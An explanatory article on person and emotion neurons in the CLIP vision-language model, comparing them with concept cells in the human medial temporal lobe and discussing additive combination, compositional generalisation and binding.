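# Neurons for People and Emotions in Vision-Language Models, and Whether Their Concepts Combine

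## How CLIP works and what it means for concepts to combine

A vision-language model is an artificial neural network that learns from images and text together. These models can sort photographs into categories and match pictures with captions, and newer ones can answer questions about what a picture shows. Researchers have found single units in some of these models that respond to a particular person or emotion, whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Much of what they know about these units comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

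Pictures rarely show a person or an emotion alone. A photograph of a smiling woman shows both, and a network's response to the combination may not follow from its responses to each one separately.

### Neurons, activations and embeddings

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function, called ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The scale is arbitrary, so an activation of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the same neuron's activations for other inputs. Training sets the weights through small automatic corrections over many examples, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will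 respond to.

An encoder is a network that turns a whole image or text into an embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers. We can picture the embedding as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, where similar inputs should give arrows that point in similar directions. A concept doesn't need its own neuron to appear in the embedding, because a direction (a fixed weighting of many neurons) can also represent it. OpenAI gave San Francisco as an example. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in the city, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

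### Learning from captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

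Training goes batch by batch. Each batch holds 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns every image into a vector and the text encoder turns every caption into a vector, without either encoder having access to the other's input. A linear projection then brings both sets of vectors into one shared space. There the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which for two vectors *u* and *v* is

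cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The denominator cancels out the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A batch of this size contains 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. For each image, the program converts its similarities with all the captions into probabilities, and the training loss is high when the true caption gets a low probability. The program does the same for each caption across all the images and averages the two losses. Adjusting the weights to reduce this loss raises the similarity between matching images and captions and lowers it for the other pairings, which is why the name includes "contrastive".

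Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted the caption's words regardless of order. Switching the simpler system from predicting words to matching images with captions made it four times as efficient. Matching is easier because the network only has to pick the right caption from those in the batch.

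To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes out the candidate labels, usually in a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds each sentence, and CLIP picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. The template helps because single-word captions are rare in the training data and because a word on its own can be ambiguous. For example, "boxer" can mean a breed of dog or an athlete. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

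The label vectors act as weights in a linear classifier. To score an image for "happy", CLIP multiplies each entry of the image's embedding by the matching weight and adds the results. (Dividing by the length of the image vector scales every label's score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same.) If the embedding of a photo of Ana smiling were the sum of a part for Ana and a part for the smile, its score for "happy" would be the sum of a contribution from each part. Much of the interest in whether CLIP's concepts add up comes from this.

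### Two designs of image encoder

OpenAI trained eight CLIP models for the original paper. Five use a ResNet as the image encoder and three use a vision transformer. The word "neuron" refers to different things in the two designs.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations. Researchers summarise the grid as one number when they want the neuron's response to the whole image. After the last convolutional layer, CLIP takes a weighted average over positions (attention pooling) and maps the result linearly to the embedding. Neurons in that layer are therefore one short step from the output, though the step is not strictly linear because the weights of the average depend on the image. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found their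 person and emotion neurons in this layer, mostly in a mid-sized model named RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons there.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, starts out the same for every image and collects information as it passes through the layers. Its final value, after a linear projection, is the image's embedding. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The neurons are inside the MLPs, at every depth, and each has one activation per token.

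Such a neuron affects the output less directly. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, started from the observation that the MLP layers' direct contribution to the embedding hardly varies from image to image. A neuron contributes mainly through the attention layers above it. When they replaced these indirect contributions with their averages in a twelve-layer model, classification worsened most for neurons in layers 8 to 10. Switching off a single neuron revealed little, because other neurons encode the same concept and compensate. So a finding about the last layer of RN50x4 may not hold for a vision transformer and has to be tested there.

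### Two senses of responding to a word

When a paper reports that a CLIP neuron responds to the word "spider", the word is nearly always in an image, either typed or handwritten. The image encoder processes it as pixels, and the text encoder is not involved. For example, OpenAI describes a Spider-Man neuron that is active for pictures of spiders, for the word "spider" when it is written in a picture, and for the superhero himself, whether drawn or in costume.

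The other sense involves typed text. The text encoder turns the string "spider" into an embedding close to those of spider pictures. This activates no neurons in the image encoder, because the two encoders share no layers and are connected only by the dot product of their outputs. Goh and colleagues set this agreement aside as less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce it. The training objective does not explicitly require CLIP to read words in pictures.

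Vision-transformer versions of CLIP pick up written words as well. *Dyslexify* (2025) overlaid photographs from 100 ImageNet categories with the name of a wrong category, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the class token at each layer of several models. At the final layer, the probes identified the written label more than 99% of the time in every model tested. Information about the written word therefore reaches the final layer, but this result alone does not show that the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog activate the same neurons, because a probe could tell the labels apart by their spelling.

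In later models that answer in text, the user's words and the image vectors pass through the same layers, so a single neuron in those layers can respond to both.

### Two people and two expressions

Suppose a researcher has many photographs of two people, Ana and Ben, each looking happy in some and sad in others, and records one neuron's average activation for each of the four combinations of person and emotion.

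| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 |

Going from sad to happy raises the activation by 2 for Ana and by 2 for Ben. Going from Ben to Ana raises it by 3 whichever expression they wear. The whole table follows from a constant of 0, plus 3 for Ana, plus 2 for happiness. A single number tests for this pattern:

interaction = *a*(Ana, happy) − *a*(Ana, sad) − *a*(Ben, happy) + *a*(Ben, sad).

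Here the interaction is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the neuron is additive. If the top-left entry were 9 instead of 5, happiness would still add 2 for Ben but would add 6 for Ana, and the interaction would be 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4. Those 4 units come from the combination of Ana and happiness, and no choice of separate contributions for each can account for them. If the entry were 4, the interaction would be −1, and the combination would be less than the sum of the separate contributions.

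Epidemiologists use the same formula to test whether two risk factors do more harm together than separately. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, call it the interaction contrast, which is zero exactly when each factor's effect is the same at both levels of the other. Neuroscientists apply the idea to brain responses. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, say that features interact when the response to their combination differs from the sum of the responses to each.

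Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a second formula for effects that multiply, which for the neuron would be *a*(Ana, happy) × *a*(Ben, sad) divided by *a*(Ana, sad) × *a*(Ben, happy), with 1 meaning no interaction. Activations of 6, 3, 2 and 1 give a ratio of 1 but an additive interaction of 2. ReLU can also create an interaction. Totals of 3, 1, 0 and −2 are additive, but ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which raises the interaction from 0 to 2 even though nothing in the network is specific to happy Ana. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to state whether they measured it before or after ReLU.

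### Adding, generalising and binding

The statement that a model "combines" concepts can mean at least three different things. Each requires more of the model than the one before, although a model can satisfy a later one without satisfying the earlier ones.

The most modest is additive combination: the representation of a mixture equals a constant plus one part for each concept. For an embedding this means that every entry passes the test in the table. Such a code is economical. With 100 people and 20 expressions, 120 parts are enough to build all 2,000 combinations. (Scaling embeddings to length 1, as CLIP does before comparing them, disturbs exact sums, so here too the point of measurement matters.)

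Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from training, such as a person lying on a cat when the training pictures only showed cats lying on people. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) defines it strictly. A classifier trained on a limited set of combinations must label all the others correctly, and training on a different suitable set must lead to the same judgements.

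Additivity alone does not guarantee this. The additive neuron in the table gives 3 for sad Ana and 2 for happy Ben, so no cut-off on its activation separates happy faces from sad ones. A classifier would also need a neuron that tracks the person, so that it could subtract Ana's share. Uselis and colleagues did prove that, for linear classifiers under standard training, generalisation in their strict sense requires additive parts, and that the parts for different concepts must be at right angles.

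Binding means recording which attribute belongs to which object or person, and it matters when a picture holds more than one of them. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two descriptions of a scene. The feature code lists which features are present anywhere, and the object code lists which objects are present, where each object is a particular bundle of features. The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa. For example, a photograph of happy Ana beside sad Ben and one of sad Ana beside happy Ben have the same feature code, "Ana, Ben, happy, sad". If the two photographs are equally likely, the feature code is missing exactly one bit of information. The paper measures binding by how much of that missing information a model's representation supplies.

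An additive code can fail to supply any of it. Suppose a neuron's activation for a photograph of two people is the sum of its activations for each person. The additive neuron then gives 5 + 0 = 5 for the first photograph and 3 + 2 = 5 for the second, while the neuron with the 9 gives 9 and 5. Under this assumption, the gap of 4 equals the interaction because the formula subtracts one arrangement from the other. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls the additive case the "superposition catastrophe" and illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear, whose summed features could equally describe a green apple and a red pear. Real encoders may avoid this problem because they need not sum over people. They could, for instance, represent the person on the left separately from the person on the right.

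Compositional generalisation does not provide binding either. Four detectors, for Ana, Ben, happy and sad, could each switch on when their concept appears anywhere in the picture. They would label a photograph of sad Ben correctly even if training never included one, but would give identical output for a photograph of happy Ana with sad Ben and one of sad Ana with happy Ben. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts leave out how attributes attach to objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses the established term "bag of words" for a model that treats its input as such an unordered set. CLIP's training does little to encourage binding, because a batch that contains "happy Ana and sad Ben" will hardly ever contain the swapped caption too, so identifying the names and moods is usually enough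 to find the match.

The opposite design would give every combination its own representation, with one for happy Ana, another for sad Ana, and so on. This conjunctive code binds features easily, but what it has learned about happy Ana doesn't help with happy Ben. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) argues that existing models' tendency to mix up objects is a sign that they build objects from shared features, since conjunctive codes would prevent these errors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) tested this directly by comparing the pattern of similarities inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers in text, with the pattern each scheme predicts. The correlation was 0.93 for shared features and 0.63 for conjunctions.

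A code can also mix the two. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied macaques choosing between two gambles, one on each side of a screen, a task that requires keeping track of which value belongs to which side. Across the five brain areas they recorded, a model with an interaction between value and side best fit the responses of 10% to 19% of neurons. Their mathematical analysis splits a population's code into an additive part and a remainder. A larger remainder means fewer binding errors but more errors when what the code represents about value on one side is applied to the other. A larger additive part makes that transfer more reliable. Three of the five areas had codes close to an even compromise.

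## Neurons in the human brain that respond to one person, from 2005

In 2005, sixteen years before OpenAI reported person neurons in CLIP, neuroscientists found cells in the human brain that fire when someone sees a picture of one particular person. Some also fire when that person's name appears on a screen. The cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming memories of facts and events. Neuroscientists now call them concept cells or concept neurons.

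### Recording single cells in patients

The recordings come from people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients, and surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't show where that is, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and wait days or weeks for seizures to occur. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from neurons during this time. Microwires 40 micrometres wide extend a few millimetres from the electrode's tip, and each picks up electrical spikes from several nearby neurons. Software sorts the spikes by shape. A cluster that seems to come from one neuron is called a single unit, and a cluster that seems to come from several but can't be separated further is called a multi-unit.

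Sorting the spikes by cell matters because the most selective cells rarely fire. One wire picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only 4% of them came from a cell that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, each six times for one second each time. In later testing sessions, they showed three to eight different pictures of every person or thing that had made a unit fire, using about 89 pictures per session on average.

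A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count between 300 milliseconds and one second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the average baseline by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

To test whether a unit responded to a person or just to a few pictures, the researchers ranked all the pictures by the unit's response. They then lowered a threshold step by step, recording the share of the person's pictures above it and the share of all other pictures above it. They plotted the first share against the second and measured the area under the curve. This area is 1 if every picture of the person ranks above every other picture, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. They repeated this for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures and called the unit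 invariant if the person's area was larger than all 99 of theirs.

Fifty-one units passed, 38 of them for a person. The test is slightly biased towards a positive result, because the researchers only tested a unit on people if at least one of their pictures had already made it fire. But the median area among the 51 was 0.94, and a chance response to one picture could hardly produce an area that high.

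The best-known unit fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and at none of the other 80 pictures in the session. Another, in a different patient, fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not at pictures of other people as Catwoman. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The buildings look alike, but the unit also fired at the words "Sydney Opera" and not at "Eiffel Tower".

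### Written and spoken names

Only eight of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study responded to both pictures of an individual and the matching name. Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven people, and represented each person or object with three pictures, a printed name and a spoken name. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her printed and spoken name. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, did the same for Saddam Hussein. Such invariance across the senses became more common at each successive stage of the medial temporal lobe.

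Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had never met before their hospital stay. The brain can therefore form such a response within a day or two.

Later studies found name responses in a larger share of cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 17 patients, in which 314 units responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. The studies used different criteria and showed the stimuli different numbers of times, so the rise since 2005 is probably due more to method than to differences in the cells. Even so, most units that were selective for a picture did not pass the test for the name.

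### The "grandmother cell" debate

The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" in 1969 for a hypothetical neuron that stands for one's grandmother and nothing else. Newspapers and magazines saw the 2005 results as proof that such cells exist. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues disagreed in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

One reason is that if only one of the medial temporal lobe's roughly one billion neurons responded to Jennifer Aniston, a study that records a thousand would almost certainly miss it. The 2014 review cites a statistical estimate that fewer than a million neurons help represent a given concept. That is an upper bound, because researchers choose pictures that matter to the patient, and those elicit more responses.

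By the same reasoning, a cell that responds to one picture in a session probably responds to many other people or objects, because a session lasts about half an hour and covers a tiny part of what the patient knows. The review's upper bound is 50 to 150 people or objects per neuron. Researchers have observed some of these extra responses. The Oprah Winfrey neuron fired weakly in response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and the Aniston unit responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Other cells responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, or to both the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower.

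Roy (2013) argued in *An extension of the localist representation theory* that grandmother cells exist and are common. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Roy counts any single cell that represents a complex concept, including a whole category such as faces or animals, regardless of how the concept is presented. The Winfrey neuron meets that definition. Roy also quotes a stricter definition from the psychologist Bowers, which requires that the cell not contribute directly to representing anything else. The Winfrey neuron's response to Goldberg counts against it under this definition. No experiment could fully confirm that a cell meets the stricter definition, because there is always another picture to try. Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of medial temporal cells respond to a concept regardless of how it is presented. In the 2005 data, 39% of the *responsive* units were invariant,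 which is only 5% of all the units recorded.

### How much the groups of cells overlap

If a group of cells represents each person, the groups for two people may overlap. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, estimated how much they do, using new recordings from six patients and earlier work. The new recordings used three pictures of each person, the written name and the spoken name, each presented 30 times, compared with six in the older studies. Of 450 units, 35 responded, to 47 identities in total.

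| What the patient sees or hears | Estimated overlap of active cells | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of one person | about 80% | A unit that responded to one picture responded to another with probability 0.78 |
| A picture and the person's name | about 40% | 38% of identities elicited a response to the written name, 45% to the spoken name |
| Two closely associated people | about 4% | An earlier study of associated people |
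| Two unrelated people | under 1% | The same earlier work |

Nobody has recorded all the cells that respond to one person. The percentages come from individual units pooled across patients, and the researchers chose the people for the new recordings because one picture of each had already made some unit fire. (Leaving out those first pictures lowers 0.78 only to 0.75.) The differences are still large. By the same paper's estimate, a familiar person activates about 0.2% of neurons in the region. If two people's groups were independent, about 0.2% of the cells that respond to one would also respond to the other. An overlap of 4% is twenty times that.

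The responses were close to all-or-nothing. A decoder given only a unit's spike counts could identify which picture of the person the patient was looking at better than chance for just 7 of 35 units. Responses to names differed more from responses to pictures than responses to different pictures did from each other. When a unit responds to two associated people, it tends to fire about equally for both, so identifying which of them is on the screen requires the wider group of active cells.

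### What happens when concepts are combined

The Aniston unit did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Since the unit was nearly silent for everything except Aniston alone, the interaction formula gives a large negative value, about equal in size to the unit's full response. This doesn't show that the cell was tuned to "Aniston without Pitt". If Pitt's presence suppressed the cell, a photograph of Pitt alone wouldn't reveal it, because firing rates, like activations after ReLU, can't go below zero. The patient may also have attended to Pitt.

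By contrast, a unit described in the 2014 review fired in response to pictures of Prince William, Kate Middleton and the two together, in a recording made four weeks before their wedding. If its responses were all-or-nothing, the picture of the couple would produce about as many spikes as a picture of either person alone, well below the sum of the two separate responses.

Attention clearly affects how these neurons respond to mixed images. In a 2010 experiment that Roy and the 2014 review describe, patients saw two superimposed pictures, each at 50% visibility, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the mixture according to which picture's neuron was firing more. Patients made the target picture fully visible in 596 of 864 trials.

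*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) studied how concepts combine when they appear one after another. Twelve patients read a question such as "Bigger?" and then saw two of four pictures in succession. Sixty-one concept neurons responded to exactly one of the four pictures and also to questions that named its subject. One of them responded to a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare them, the neuron fired again during the strawberry, with a delay about 400 milliseconds longer than in its normal response to the tie. It did not do so when the patient was only counting red crosses on the screen or was comparing each picture with a third thing. Thirty-three of the 61 neurons showed this late response. Across all the concept neurons, the late firing was reliable for questions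 about meaning but not for "Brighter?", which patients can answer from the pictures' appearance alone.

During the second picture, pairs of neurons recorded close together tended to fire in sequence, first the cell for that picture and then the cell for the earlier one. The comparison therefore appeared as activity in two existing cells. Bausch and colleagues interpret the late firing partly as a sign that the patient's attention has returned to the tie. Their selection rule would have excluded a cell that responded only to the tie and strawberry together, so the experiment can't show that no such cells exist.

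Niediek and colleagues studied longer combinations by building a short story for each patient from 6 to 12 pictures that had made units fire. Patients learned the story in the evening, and the researchers recorded their neurons through the night. During deep sleep, the concept cells for the story's contents became active together, especially during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast hippocampal activity. The order in which the cells fired did not match the order of the story, but the next morning patients recalled 94% of the items correctly in sequence, so the brain must store the order in some other way. The cells had their preferences before the patients saw the story, so the new memory linked cells that were already tuned.

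All these experiments start by picking out cells that prefer one thing. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) instead analysed whole populations of neurons. After patients learned to perform inference in a task, the geometry of their hippocampal activity reflected the task's hidden structure, in a format the researchers call abstract or disentangled. In this format each variable has its own direction, much as in an additive code, but individual cells need not be selective for one variable. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026), patients chased prey in a video game, and hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, and of where the patient was looking. Concept cells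 are therefore only part of how the hippocampus represents things.

### Comparing the brain with CLIP

In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) tested the resemblance using existing fMRI data from five people who had each seen 50 photographs of ImageNet categories 35 times. They calculated how different the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of photographs, giving a 50-by-50 table. They then made the same kind of table from the final features of each network and measured how well the tables matched.

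As a group, models trained on more than one kind of input, such as images with text, matched the hippocampus better than purely visual models or language models did, but CLIP's own advantage over an ordinary ResNet was not statistically significant. The five people's tables did not agree with one another across the whole hippocampus, so the researchers kept only the 30 most active voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue), the number at which agreement peaked. Each voxel contains far too many neurons for the scans to reveal a concept cell.

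Individual CLIP neurons and concept cells respond to similar things, but their responses arise differently. Both can respond to photographs, a drawing and the written name of one person, and may also respond to something closely related. CLIP's activations depend only on the picture, whereas concept cells also fire when patients imagine or recall a person with no picture present. When researchers flashed the same picture for the same short time, the cells fired only when the patient recognised it. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells selective for a noun fire again at a pronoun that refers to it, so their response to "she" depends on the rest of the text.

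These differences fit the medial temporal lobe's role in memory. People who have lost parts of it on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures, whereas CLIP uses the last layer of its image encoder to classify them. Concept cells can also start responding to a new person within days, while CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. But CLIP is much easier to study. A hospital session records a few dozen neurons while a patient views about a hundred pictures, but anyone with a copy of CLIP can record every neuron in a layer for millions of images.

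## Person and emotion neurons found in CLIP in 2021

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh and colleagues reported that its image encoder contains neurons much like the concept cells in the human brain. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh had found the first one, the Spider-Man neuron, while looking through the images that most strongly activated individual neurons. The group named these units multimodal neurons because each responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing.

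*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) had shown something similar in a much smaller network, which took in people's faces and names and combined them in a layer of 512 units. With sparse coding, which keeps most units inactive at any moment, 306 of the 512 responded to both faces and names. In an ordinary autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, only 27 did. Both networks received faces and names as separate inputs, whereas CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels.

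Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models of different sizes and found multimodal neurons in all of them. The neurons seemed similar in an earlier experimental version that learned to predict captions, so training a model to match images with captions is probably not essential for producing them.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The quickest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. When OpenAI published the study, it put the top images for every neuron in RN50x4 into Microscope, its online catalogue of neurons, so anyone could check the researchers' labels.

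Chelsea Voss, another co-author, tested the neurons on dictionary words printed as images. A neuron that responds to both smiling faces and a picture of the word "joy" links writing with faces. But raw activations can be misleading. In RN50, a smaller CLIP model, the neuron with the highest activation for the printed word "Trump" responds to text in general. Subtracting each neuron's activation for a meaningless string, "eeeeee", revealed the neurons that respond to the particular word. When comparing printed words with one another, Goh and colleagues similarly subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words, which removed whatever all pictures of black text on a white background have in common.

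Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. A program starts from an arbitrary image, calculates how each pixel must change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. This works poorly for a neuron that responds to very different things, such as a face, a logo and a name, because the program tends to draw a jumble of them or only one. The researchers therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme.

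To do this, they split the network below the neuron into two parts. The first part, *g*, turns the image *x* into the activations of a lower layer, and the second part, *f*, turns those into the neuron's activation. They collected images on a theme, such as faces, and trained a linear probe on the lower layer to distinguish them from ordinary images. The probe's weights, *w*, indicate which lower-layer activations are typical of faces. The program then looks for the image that maximises

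*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*))).

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, ∇*f* measures how much a small increase in each lower-layer activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron. Weighting these contributions by *w* rewards the ones typical of faces. A simpler second term, *w* · *g*(*x*), rewards anything that looks like a face, whether or not it affects the neuron, and it gave much worse images.

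The researchers built probes for faces, poses, text, logos, architecture, interiors and nature. They sometimes learned new facts from the resulting images. For example, the image for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which they then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

All three methods focus on what activates a neuron most, but most images activate it much less. For a few neurons, the researchers therefore divided the range from the lowest activation to the highest into equal intervals and sampled the same number of images from each. Activations far from zero are so rare that the researchers had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled more than 1,500 images for three neurons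 this way.

A neuron's top images could differ a lot from the images it usually responded to. Cammarata and his colleagues used more than 400 images to study one of three neurons for parts of Africa, the one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The images at the highest activations showed flags, country names and other national symbols, but most of those at medium activations, which are far more common, showed people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called it a neuron for a country or region and missed that it mostly responds to ethnicity in everyday use.

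The labelled samples show what an activation of a given size usually means, but they can't show how many pictures of a subject the neuron misses. Nearly all images have activations close to zero, so even if the neuron failed to respond to many photographs of its subject, a small sample of those images would contain hardly any of them. To check for such misses, the researchers also collected pictures of particular people and measured the neuron's response to each.

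### The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in the layer. Besides the spiders, printed word and costumed hero mentioned earlier, it responds to spider-themed icons, to Spider-Man's civilian identity, Peter Parker, and to heroes and villains from fifty years of Spider-Man comics and films. Its subject is therefore closer to the whole Spider-Man world than to one character. For comparison, Goh and colleagues chose a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

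Other neurons respond to real people, including Jesus Christ, Hitler and Lady Gaga. The Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. The Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols, historical documents and, more loosely, German food. The researchers found no counterpart to the brain's Jennifer Aniston cell, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

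They examined the Donald Trump neuron most closely. It responds strongly to photographs, effigies and caricatures of him, and also to his political symbols and slogans, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Cammarata sorted about 650 images from across its range. More than 90% of those above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. (The unit is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation over the dataset, counted from zero. In a bell curve, 30 would be impossibly high, but these activations have much longer tails.)

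To compare the Trump neuron's responses to different people, the researchers searched Google Images for photographs of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone" and removed any that did not clearly show the person's face. Using the same kind of scene for everyone makes the podium or the crowd less likely to explain differences in response. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues describe this pattern as a landscape of associations with the person as the highest peak.

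The Trump neuron's activation differs between Trump and Pence, whereas concept cells in the brain tended to fire about equally for two associated people. The neuron's activation therefore carries some information about which man is in the picture, but it isn't enough to identify Pence, because an unclear picture of Trump could produce the same medium activation as a clear one of Pence.

The images that pushed the neuron's activation furthest below zero included the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelled sample contained only four images related to Black or gay rights, so the researchers searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at their activations. Most had activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Images of specific symbols, such as rainbow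 flags or photographs of King, consistently reached −4 or lower, while a picture of several Black teenagers with raised fists reached only −2.5.

These negative values show which kinds of picture count as evidence against Trump in the earlier layers, but they exist only before ReLU. After ReLU, the neuron outputs the same zero for a rainbow flag as for a picture unrelated to Trump, so none of that information reaches the final embedding through this neuron.

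### Who gets a neuron, and how the others are represented

Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing 'Trump neurons'* (2024) reported a podcast interview in which Chris Olah, a co-author who later co-founded Anthropic, said the team couldn't pinpoint the reason. He guessed that it was how much people were talking about Trump at the time. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. In the models they had, several neurons responded weakly to her but more strongly to something else.

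Models differ in which other people they have neurons for. This seems to depend on how often a person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them, but chance also plays a part. Neurons for places vary too. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, and in those the neuron for Europe seemed to cover it. The researchers suggest that a concept is less likely to get its own neuron when it fits into a larger category. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious larger region to fit into.

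The vast majority of people that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents each of them with a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron's weaker response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence. Sharing neurons this way leaves more of the layer for places, brands and art styles. Goh and colleagues give examples but don't list all the neurons that help represent any one person, so their study doesn't establish how few are enough to tell Pence from Bannon.

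The associations can be offensive as well as useful. OpenAI reported a neuron for the Middle East linked to terrorism, one for immigration that responds to Latin America, and one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. If the code for a person or group includes neurons like these, it also includes prejudices from the training data.

### Emotion neurons

CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions. The researchers think this is because a slight change in someone's expression can change what a picture is about, and therefore its caption. Most of these neurons respond to human faces, body language, animals' expressions, drawings and written words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden, and to slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF". A few respond to whole scenes, like the "creative" neuron, which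 is active for art studios. Creativity is not usually considered an emotion, but it appears on some of the charts that psychologists use to list feelings. The "silly expression" neuron is narrower and responds mainly to pouting "duckface" selfies and peace signs.
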